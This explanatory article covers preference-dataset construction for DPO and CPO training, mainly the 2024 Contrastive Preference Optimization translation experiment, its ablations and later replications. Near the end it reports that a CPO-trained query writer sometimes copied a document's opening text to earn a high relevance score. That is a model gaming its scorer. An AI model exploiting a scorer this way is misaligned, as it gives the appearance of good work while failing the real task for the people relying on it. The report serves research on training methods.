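# Building preference datasets with automatic scorers, using good but flawed outputs as the rejected side

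## Preference pairs and what training does with them

Each example in a preference dataset holds a prompt and two outputs, one to favour and one to avoid. Training a language model on the example makes the first output more likely relative to the second. Developers originally built these datasets by asking people which of two outputs they preferred. Many now use an automatic scorer instead, which is any program that reads an output and returns a number for its quality. The scorer may be a translation quality metric, a reward model (a network that predicts human judgements) or a language model prompted to give a rating. The developer generates several outputs per prompt, scores them all and keeps two, so the resulting dataset contains no human labels.

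The rejected output in a preference pair can be a good one. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) built a translation dataset this way in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, hoping that steering a model away from good but imperfect translations would teach it to get the details right. Whether this can work depends first on how the training loss uses each pair.

### From three candidates to one pair

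Suppose the prompt asks for an English translation of "Der Zug nach Bonn fällt heute wegen eines Streiks aus". Three systems each produce one output for this prompt, called a candidate, and a scorer rates each candidate out of 100. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn is cancelled today because of a strike. | 92 | chosen output |
| The train to Bonn is not running today because of a strike. | 88 | none |
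| The train to Bonn is cancelled today. | 81 | rejected output |

The preference pair consists of the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. Some papers call the two outputs "preferred" and "dispreferred". The score gap, the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's, is 11 points. The rejected translation is fluent and everything in it is true, and its only fault is that it leaves out the strike.

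The word "triplet" has two meanings in this literature. Xu and colleagues use it for three candidate translations of one sentence, such as the three rows of the table. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) uses it for the finished record of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. Each triplet in Xu and colleagues' sense therefore includes a middle-scored output that is not used in the loss.

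### Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected side

The simplest way to use the table would be to throw away everything except the top row and train the model to reproduce it. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ generates $y$. The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

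where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so SFT raises the probability of the given text one token at a time.

This formula has no term for an output that the model should avoid. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of the right token lowers those of the other tokens a little. But the two translations above share their first seven words, and SFT on the chosen one makes those seven words more likely in both. SFT favours one translation over the other only at the eighth position, where one has "because" and the other stops.

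Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, measured the effect by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses in a set of human-labelled dialogues. They also tracked the log-probability of the rejected responses, which the model never trained on. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than their chosen counterparts. This is one small model on one dataset, but the mechanism is general, because the two responses in a pair tend to be the same sort of text and SFT makes that sort of text more likely. Xu and colleagues add that training a model to imitate its data does not push it to become better than the data.

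### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

To make use of the rejected output, a loss needs some rule that connects quality with preference. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It gives each output a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

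Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

Before 2023 the standard procedure had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to human preferences with this formula, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's expected reward, less a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result, that the second stage has an exact solution:

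$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

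The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair have the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for an output's probability now divided by its probability before training. With $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one,

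$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right],\qquad m=\beta\big(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big).$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more the chosen output has gained than the rejected one, and the loss shrinks as $m$ grows. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from its starting point to reach a given margin.

The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

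Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term inside the brackets raises the probability of the chosen output, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected output. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the model's margin puts the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when the model already separates the pair well, so pairs the model has already learned contribute little to the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that leaving this weight out can make the model degenerate.

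Because the loss depends on a difference, it can fall while both outputs become less likely, as long as the rejected output's likelihood falls faster (*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, 2026, appendix). This is how over-rejection happens, when making a good rejected output less likely also makes the similar chosen output less likely.

### Only the order reaches the loss

The DPO formula does not include the scores 92 and 81. If the scorer had given the third translation 12 instead of 81, the record, the loss and the gradient would all be the same. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) made this criticism early on in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) restate it in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, writing that the objective "uses the preference direction but not its strength".

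The weight $\sigma(-m)$ does not make up for the missing score gap either. At the first step the model is identical to its frozen copy, so $m$ is zero and every pair gets a weight of exactly one half, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows. A pair whose rejected side is a page of gibberish gets the same weight as one whose rejected side is a translation with one missing phrase. The weights differ later in training, but they follow the model's own margin, not the scorer's. *Less is More* (2025) found a weak correlation between the two margins.

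The text of the rejected output still matters. For a simplified model, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* shows that each update follows the difference between the features of the two outputs, so whatever they have in common drops out. In the Bonn pair, the first seven words are the same in both translations, so their contributions to the DPO gradient cancel exactly, and the gradient comes only from the point where one translation goes on to mention the strike and the other ends. This is the best case for good but flawed rejected outputs, because a near miss isolates the flaw. But the loss contains no information about how much the flaw matters. If the scorer makes a label error and puts the worse output on the chosen side, the first update is just as strong in the wrong direction.

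In the original theory, the labels do convey the strength of a preference, but indirectly. Rafailov and colleagues assume that labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Judges would then often disagree about two nearly equal outputs, and over many labels the model would learn from the disagreement that the two are close. A scorer that always prefers the output with the higher score gives a pair the same label every time. The loss for such a pair has no finite minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it, even when the two scores are almost equal.

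Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where this leads without assuming that Bradley-Terry is true. Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ be how often $y$ turns up as the chosen output for a prompt, and $p_l(y\mid x)$ how often it turns up as the rejected one. If the two sides are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

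An output's quality affects the optimum only through how often the output is chosen or rejected, so losing by 1 point counts the same as losing by 80. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an output that is rejected twice as often as it is chosen has its original probability multiplied by $(1/2)^{10}$, or about a thousandth, before normalisation. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a dataset with one pair per prompt gives only a crude estimate of the frequencies, but the formula shows the direction in which the loss pushes the probabilities.

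Plain DPO ignores the score gap, but some methods put it back into the loss. Amini and colleagues subtract an offset inside the sigmoid, replacing $\sigma(m)$ with $\sigma(m-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ grows with the score gap. A pair with $\Delta=1$ starts with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the model has to separate the two responses further before the weight becomes small. Direct Nash Optimization, a method related to DPO, uses a soft target in its theoretical form, so a near tie requires only a small margin. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements the practical version, which replaces the soft target with a DPO-style loss and keeps only pairs whose ratings are far enough apart.

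### CPO as a change to DPO

Contrastive Preference Optimization, or CPO, is the loss that Xu and colleagues designed for their translation pairs. It differs from DPO in two respects. DPO has to hold the frozen model in memory and run it alongside the model in training, which by their account doubles both the memory and the processing time. They replaced it with a uniform model that gives every output the same probability. Its two terms cancel, leaving

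$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(z)\right],\qquad z=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

They then added the SFT loss on the chosen output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right].$$

CPO's formula, like DPO's, does not include the score gap. DPO compares each output's probability with its own starting value, whereas CPO compares the probabilities of the two outputs directly. Length therefore matters in CPO from the first step, because every extra token lowers an output's log-probability, and a long chosen output tends to start with a lower log-probability than a short rejected one.

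Xu and colleagues justify the uniform model with an upper bound that rests on a strong assumption. They suppose that the frozen model is the ideal policy $\pi_w$, which matches the chosen data perfectly, so that $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$ for every pair. The DPO loss on a pair is then $-\log\sigma\big(z+\beta\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)\big)$. They add $\beta\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)$, which is constant during training, to this loss. Because no probability exceeds one, the sum is at most $-\log\sigma(z)$, the CPO preference term. Lowering the CPO term therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss plus this constant.

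People don't run this version of DPO, since ordinary DPO uses the frozen starting model as its reference. The proof also has a gap. A policy that gives the chosen output probability one must give every other output probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the "constant" is not finite. Letting $\pi_w(y_l\mid x)$ shrink towards zero fixes the algebra, but the bound then reduces to $\log(1+e^{-z})\ge -z$, which is true of any number $z$. This gives little reason to expect CPO to behave like DPO, so the case for CPO has to come from experiments.

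The extra SFT term has a sounder basis. Xu and colleagues begin with a constraint that the model stay close to $\pi_w$ and turn it into a penalty with a weight of 1. Under the same assumption, that $\pi_w$ always produces the chosen output, this penalty reduces to the SFT loss on that output. The term therefore pulls the model towards the chosen outputs, whereas DPO's frozen model keeps it near its starting point.

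### One pair by hand

Suppose the model gives the chosen Bonn translation a log-probability of −20 and the shorter, rejected one −18. The rejected translation is then about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Xu and colleagues used,

$$z=0.1\times(-20)-0.1\times(-18)=-0.2,\qquad -\log\sigma(-0.2)=-\log 0.450\approx 0.80.$$

The SFT term adds 20, for a total of about 20.80. The DPO loss would start at $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$ on this pair, as on every pair.

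Differentiating the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities gives the size and direction of the push on each translation. The preference term pushes the chosen translation up and the rejected one down by the same amount, $\beta\,\sigma(0.2)\approx 0.055$. The SFT term adds 1 to the upward push on the chosen translation, for a total of 1.055, so with these settings CPO is mostly SFT plus a small push away from the rejected side. (Averaging the SFT term over tokens would make the imbalance smaller.) These figures cover only the direct effects. The SFT term also raises the probability of the seven words that the two translations share, so the rejected translation may well become more likely overall even as the model learns not to stop after "today".

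Two possible later states of the same pair show what the SFT term is for:

| Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Preference term | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | −18 | 0.80 | 20 |
| −18 | −20 | 0.60 | 18 |
| −22 | −24 | 0.60 | 22 |

In the last row, both translations are less likely than at the start, but the preference term is exactly as low as in the row above. Only the SFT term shows that the model has become worse at producing the translation it was supposed to learn.

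## The 2024 translation experiment behind the practice

In 2023 Haoran Xu and others built ALMA-13B, a translation model, from Meta's LLaMA-2. They trained it first on text in several languages and then, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on translations written by people. It beat other models of its size but trailed GPT-4 and the winners of WMT, the annual machine translation competition. Because the quality of a model trained with SFT depends on the quality of its data, Xu and colleagues checked how good the human translations were.

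### Scoring the human references

The sentences came from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. Xu and colleagues had ALMA-13B and GPT-4 translate all 2,009 sentences in its development and test portions between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two automatic scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then rated the model outputs and the human references. Both are neural networks with about 10 billion parameters, and both can score a translation against its source sentence without a reference.

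| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL | Beats reference | XCOMET | Beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Human reference | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| Into English | ALMA-13B | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English | Human reference | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| Out of English | ALMA-13B | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

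ALMA's translations into English outscored the human reference for 73% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 60% on XCOMET. Xu and colleagues give a Chinese sentence about Haitian politics as an example. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while the translations from both translation models include the full name, Provisional Electoral Council. They consider the reference flawed because it omits part of the source.

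The into-English figures probably overstate the models' performance. The makers of FLORES-200 took English sentences from Wikimedia sites and had professionals translate them into the other languages, so the English "reference" is the original sentence and the Chinese "source" is a translation of it. In the Martelly example, the Chinese translator presumably added the council's full name, and the models kept it when translating back into English, which made the original look incomplete next to the Chinese. The out-of-English figures are a fairer comparison with human translators. There the references score slightly higher on average, but the scorers still rated the model's output higher for between 35% and 49% of sentences, which casts doubt on whether the human translation should always be the one to imitate.

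### Building the pairs

The dataset uses the same sentences, the same two systems and the same two scorers. Each of the 2,009 sentences appears in ten directions, which gives 20,090 prompts. The procedure for each prompt has four steps:

1. Collect three candidates: the human reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA-13B's translation.
2. Score each candidate with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET and average the two scores.
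3. Make the candidate with the highest average the chosen output and the one with the lowest average the rejected output.
4. Discard the middle-scored output.

This is best-against-worst pairing with three candidates. The human reference is treated like the other two, so it can become the chosen output, become the rejected output or be discarded. All three sources are well represented in the data. For German, ALMA-13B supplied 46%, GPT-4 37% and the references 17%. For Czech, the shares were 32%, 41% and 27%.

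For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues added a small set of human judgments to the automatically scored pairs. People had compared GPT-4 with Google Translate on English Wikipedia sentences translated into German and Chinese, and they called 485 of the 2,112 comparisons a tie. Training on the automatic pairs alone gave average scores at least as high. The average KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English was 85.75 without the human labels and 85.74 with them, and for translation into English it was 82.55 without and 82.43 with. Xu and colleagues suspect that the ties and the judges' own biases weakened the human data.

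Training used few computing resources. The researchers started from ALMA-13B, applied the CPO loss and used low-rank adaptation to update only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size.

### Hard negatives

SFT on the best of the three candidates would already have used the good model translations, but without a rejected side. A strong translation system makes few gross errors, and its remaining faults are small, such as a dropped phrase, so Xu and colleagues wanted rejected outputs with similarly small faults.

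The idea comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods in which a model learns by telling a matching item from non-matching ones, called negatives. For example, the model may have to recognise which of many image crops comes from the same photograph as a given crop. If $s^+$ is the model's score for the true match and $s_1^-,\dots,s_K^-$ are its scores for the negatives, a common loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j^-}}.$$

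The push on negative $j$ is proportional to $e^{s_j^-}$ divided by the whole denominator. A negative that the model already scores far below the match gets almost no push, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The model learns mainly from hard negatives, which it could mistake for the match.

With a single negative, the loss simplifies to $-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$. Setting $s=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ gives the preference term of CPO, so the same reasoning applies, and the weight on a pair is $\sigma(-z)$ with $z=s^+-s^-$. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose rejected output has a log-probability 10 below the chosen one's has a weight of 0.27. If the gap is 40, the weight is 0.018 and the pair barely affects the preference term. These weights apply from the first training step, whereas DPO gives every pair a weight of one half at the start.

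The analogy is limited because two crops from different photographs certainly don't match, whereas a rejected translation is only one that a fallible scorer rated lower. Xu and colleagues also choose the lower-scoring of the two possible rejected outputs, which will usually be the easier negative. The rejected outputs are still hard, but only because strong translators produced all three candidates.

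*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which studies how to make web pages more prominent in AI-generated search answers, does look for hard negatives, meaning rejected items that are reliably worse than the chosen one but as close to it as possible. It compares combinations of rewriting strategies and measures how well each performs over repeated trials. The best combination becomes the chosen side. The rejected side is the combination that differs from it in the fewest strategies, among those that a statistical test shows did worse. A translation dataset with one score per candidate can't use this rule because it has no repeated measurements to test.

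### Results

Xu and colleagues tested their models on sentences from the 2021 and 2022 WMT competitions. They compared CPO with plain DPO and with SFT on the chosen outputs. All three methods started from ALMA-13B and used the same preference data.

| Training | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
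| SFT on chosen outputs | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

To judge whether such differences matter, Xu and colleagues used published estimates of how often people agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. By these estimates, people agree with either scorer 80% of the time when the systems differ by 1.24 points, but only 60% of the time when they differ by about 0.4.

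The experiment makes a strong case for using rejected outputs when translating out of English. SFT on the chosen outputs slightly lowered both scores, while CPO beat SFT by 3.32 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.51 on XCOMET. The case is much weaker for translation into English, where SFT alone achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of it on XCOMET. CPO beat SFT there by 0.44 and 0.71 points respectively, differences that human judges would confirm only somewhat more than half the time.

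The pattern also appears with a smaller model, ALMA-7B. Its KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English was 80.80. CPO raised it to 83.34, while SFT lowered it to 80.38 and DPO to 80.01. On the WMT 2023 test set, which covers six translation directions, CPO raised the 13B model's average from 76.00 to 78.97 on KIWI-XXL and from 87.16 to 89.74 on XCOMET.

DPO failed even though it had the same rejected outputs to learn from. Xu and colleagues also tested DPO with the SFT term added to its loss. This version had a KIWI-XXL score of 84.74 for translation out of English, against 82.07 for plain DPO, so most of the gap between DPO and CPO comes from the SFT term. But SFT alone scored 82.42, so the term does little without a rejected output to contrast with. In this experiment, good but flawed rejected outputs helped only when the loss also kept the probability of the chosen outputs from falling.

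The scorers that picked the training pairs also graded the trained model, which could inflate its results. Xu and colleagues address this with a human evaluation and with runs that use only one of the two scorers to build the pairs. Although the scorers' grades rose, BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences a translation shares with the human reference, fell from 31.87 to 27.03 for translations out of English. Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong systems, which can translate well in words that the reference does not use.

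### Natural and artificially damaged rejected outputs

The main results show that CPO works with good rejected outputs, but worse ones might have worked just as well. To find out, Xu and colleagues built a second dataset with the same chosen outputs, but replaced each rejected output with a damaged copy of the chosen one. They made these copies by deleting words with a probability of 15% and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. For example, "The train to Bonn is cancelled today because of a strike" might become "The to Bonn is cancelled because today of strike".

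| Rejected outputs | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged copies of the chosen output | 83.13 | 92.80 | 82.18 | 88.23 |
| Natural translations with the lowest score | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

For translation from English, using damaged copies as the rejected outputs lowered scores by 2.61 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.25 on XCOMET. This removed nearly all of the gain over ALMA-13B before preference training, which had scored 82.66 and 92.76. For translation into English, the scores fell by only 0.25 and 0.88 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected output matters.

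That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because the natural and damaged rejected outputs differ in more than quality, and any of the other differences could explain the result on its own. The natural outputs are fluent, while the damaged ones are garbled. The natural ones usually come from a different translator than the chosen output and may phrase the whole sentence differently, whereas a damaged copy keeps most of the chosen output's words. The errors also differ in how likely ALMA-13B is to make them. It might well leave out the strike, so training it not to is useful, but it was never likely to write "The to Bonn".

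On all four measures, CPO with damaged copies scores within 0.75 points of plain SFT on the same chosen outputs. This is what we would expect from the weight $\sigma(-z)$. A scrambled sentence is extremely improbable under a competent translation model, so $z$ starts out large, the preference term contributes little, and the model learns almost entirely from the SFT term. Xu and colleagues did not report these weights, so this is an inference from the formula. If it is right, the damaged copies failed because they were implausible. The experiment did not include a dataset of rejected outputs that were both poor and plausible, such as fluent translations with a badly wrong meaning.

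Cleaner labels probably don't explain why the natural outputs did better. A damaged copy is almost always worse than its original, so the damaged dataset must have contained very few label errors, while the natural one relied on the scorers to get close calls right.

A direct test of how the quality of rejected outputs affects training would vary only that quality, keeping their source and fluency fixed. Xu and colleagues could have easily approximated this with the candidates they discarded, by training on the top-scored output against the middle-scored one. The rejected output would have been better and the score gap smaller, with the same three translators supplying the text. Xu and colleagues did not run this comparison or try keeping all three candidates. Their experiment supports using good but flawed translations rather than artificial noise on the rejected side, at least when translating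 out of English, but it provides no evidence that discarding the middle output helps.

### Removing GPT-4 or ALMA

In another ablation, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the dataset twice, once without GPT-4's translations and once without ALMA-13B's, leaving each prompt with only the human reference and one system's output. Performance dropped notably on translation out of English when ALMA's outputs were missing, and dropped on translation into English when GPT-4's were missing. They conclude that both systems contribute.

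The average scores on FLORES-200 suggest different reasons for the two drops. GPT-4 had the best average of the three candidates for translation into English, so removing it probably made the chosen outputs worse. ALMA had the worst average for translation out of English, behind both GPT-4 and the human references, so removing it should hardly have hurt the chosen outputs and should have improved the rejected ones. The drop therefore suggests that the model benefits from training on its own mistakes as rejected outputs, even though they are worse than the alternatives. This would count against the view that a better rejected output is always more useful.

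This reading is tentative because the ablation changes more than the source. Going from three candidates to two also removes the middle output and tends to narrow the score gap.

### Use since 2024

In January 2024 much of the interest in the paper came from its comparison with GPT-4. On KIWI-XXL, Xu and colleagues' trained model, ALMA-13B-R, beat GPT-4 by 85.74 to 83.83 when translating out of English and came within 0.2 points of it when translating into English. That comparison is now out of date. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, measured ALMA-13B-R at 85.30 on XCOMET over six directions of WMT 2023, against 89.16 for GPT-4o, itself a 2024 model. Two of the six directions involve Japanese, which was not in the CPO dataset. On the other four, ALMA-13B-R still trails, averaging 87.07 against GPT-4o's 89.04.

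The training recipe has aged better than the model. Wang and colleagues reran it on GemmaX2-28-9B, a newer translation model, with eight candidates per sentence. Four came from GPT-4o-mini and four from the model itself, and KIWI-XXL supplied the scores for CPO. The average XCOMET scores were:

| Training of GemmaX2-28-9B | XCOMET |
|---|---|
| None | 87.16 |
| SFT on the top-ranked candidates | 87.79 |
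| DPO | 88.48 |
| CPO | 88.59 |

Using the rejected side again improves on SFT alone, by 0.80 points here and by 0.37 on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The main difference from the 2024 experiment is that DPO works almost as well as CPO here. Plain DPO's failure on ALMA evidently does not generalize to all translation data.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used CPO with a simpler set of candidates. The model being trained translates each sentence twice, once by always taking the most probable next token and once with some randomness. The translation that scores higher on COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference, becomes the chosen output. Unlike the 2024 experiment, this setup doesn't use GPT-4, uses the human reference for scoring instead of as a candidate, and has no middle output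 to discard because there are only two candidates.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same additional sentences without preference pairs. CPO did better for all three models, by 0.57 COMET points for Qwen3-4B, 0.36 for Qwen3-8B and 0.12 for Llama-3-8B. By the agreement estimates Xu and colleagues used, the largest difference corresponds to about 80% agreement with human judges and the smallest to about 55%.

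Other translation work forms the pairs differently. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) builds its data from successive revisions of a translation and keeps every pair in which one version outscores another, so it uses the intermediate versions too. *CAPO* (2025) uses no scorer. It takes a machine translation as the rejected output and a human-corrected version of it as the chosen one. The rejected output is therefore a naturally occurring near miss whose faults a human editor has found, but each pair takes an editor's time, and the training set has only 800 pairs.

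Outside translation, *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) applied CPO to dialogue, training a very small model to favour a larger teacher's continuations. The closest copy of the original design is *InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write search queries for documents, for use as training data for search engines. Each document had three candidate queries: one from an existing dataset, one from a 70-billion-parameter teacher model and one from the 8-billion-parameter student. The query with the highest relevance score was the chosen output, and the one with the lowest was the rejected output.

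The student learned to write queries that scored higher, but the search results did not improve reliably. Krastev and colleagues used the queries to train a reranker, a model that puts search results in order, and compared it with one trained on the untuned student's queries. With the original prompt, ranking quality fell on three of four test collections, including from 0.845 to 0.778 on a set of COVID-19 papers. It rose on the fourth, a collection of arguments, from 0.126 to 0.253. A new prompt raised that last figure to 0.609, but they did not test it without CPO, so we cannot separate the prompt's effect from CPO's.

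In one of Krastev and colleagues' sample outputs, the CPO-trained model copied the opening of the document, a paper on a group of blood disorders, instead of writing a query. The copied text had a relevance score of 99.6, while the human-written query scored 36.1. The researchers had seen this kind of copying and capped the scores of training examples to prevent it, but the trained model still did it occasionally.

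## Where the candidate outputs come from

Xu and colleagues used three candidates, one each from the model they were training, a stronger system and human translators. They needed some variety because a scorer can only rank outputs that differ in quality. But texts from different sources also differ in length, formatting and phrasing. If one source supplies most of the chosen outputs, training rewards these traits of that source along with its quality.

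Developers have four main options:

| Source of candidates | Main cost | Unintended differences between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the model being trained | Generating and scoring dozens of outputs per prompt | Few, but the samples may be too alike to rank |
| Several systems | Fees or hardware for the other models | Each system's style, length and formatting |
| Human-written texts | Writers' time, unless the texts already exist | Human phrasing, and details added or left out |
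| Edited versions of one output | An editor's time, or almost nothing for automatic damage | Traces of the editing, such as scrambled word order |

Using strong outside models can be expensive. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of having GPT-4o rate the candidates for one chat dataset of 271,000 prompts at about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had a single small model write all the chosen outputs, which cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of the original.

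Sampling from the model being trained avoids outside systems, but a strong model's samples can be nearly identical in quality. In *Judging to Improve* (2026), researchers showed an automatic judge pairs of samples from a generator of 3D furniture models, then swapped the order within each pair. The judge reversed its verdict on 15 of 16 pairs, so its preferences were useless as labels. They got usable pairs by generating the rejected side with a deliberately poor setting, 2 sampling steps instead of 25. In translation, developers more often draw many samples and hope that the best and worst differ enough in quality.

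### Rebuilding the three-system data

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, tested how much the choice of sources matters. They rebuilt Xu and colleagues' dataset from the same three candidates per sentence, but picked the pairs with XCOMET alone. They then trained ALMA-13B with CPO and evaluated its translations with the neural scorers and with chrF, which counts the short character sequences a translation shares with the human reference.

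The results for translation out of English are below. The evaluation set-up differs from the one Xu and colleagues used, so these scores can be compared only with one another.

| Candidates used for CPO | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (ALMA-13B) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| All three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Without ALMA's translations | 92.74 | 83.13 | 48.54 |
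| Without GPT-4's translations | 92.22 | 83.16 | 46.82 |
| Without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |

When the candidates came from all three sources, CPO raised both neural scores but lowered chrF by 1.80 points. SFT on the same chosen outputs raised chrF to 50.28, so the loss came from adding the rejected outputs. When the human references were removed from the pool, CPO raised chrF.

However, removing the references shrank the gain on KIWI-XXL from 2.43 points to 0.80. It is also unclear whether the lower chrF meant worse translations. On MetricX, a neural metric from Google on which lower is better, the model improved from 1.83 to 1.64 with all three sources, but only to 1.78 without the references. The model may have moved to different but equally good wording. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not run a human evaluation that could settle this.

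Removing ALMA's translations here lowered the XCOMET score by only 0.01 points and the KIWI-XXL score by 0.47. This weakens the suggestion from Xu and colleagues' ablation that a model benefits from its own mistakes on the rejected side, although the two experiments used different scorers to pick pairs.

### Forcing one source onto the chosen side

In another test, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the human reference as the chosen output in every pair. They kept only pairs where XCOMET scored the reference higher than the rejected translation, so there were no label errors according to XCOMET's scores.

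| Training out of English | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 91.91 | 49.49 |
| SFT on the references | 92.35 | 50.12 |
| CPO with the references always chosen | 86.97 | 39.81 |

SFT on the references improved both scores, so they were good enough to imitate. Contrasting them with machine translations caused the damage. XCOMET fell from 90.80 to 79.03 for Czech and from 89.15 to 76.02 for Icelandic, fell less for Chinese, and rose slightly for German and Russian. chrF fell by more than 7 points in all five languages. Always using GPT-4's translation as the chosen output did less harm (XCOMET was 90.50) but was still worse than SFT on the same translations.

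When chrF is the scorer, a human reference among the candidates is always chosen, because chrF compares it with itself and gives it a perfect score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that training on these pairs with CPO lowered the model's chrF from 49.49 to 42.50. When they removed the references from the candidates and picked pairs with chrF again, training raised the model's chrF to 51.11.

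### How a model learns the source instead of the quality

Surprisingly, a model trained to prefer human references can end up sharing less text with them. This is probably because preference training pushes the model in the direction from the rejected output to the chosen one, and the model can overshoot the chosen output.

Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold headings. Their model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers instead reduced the number to 4.4.

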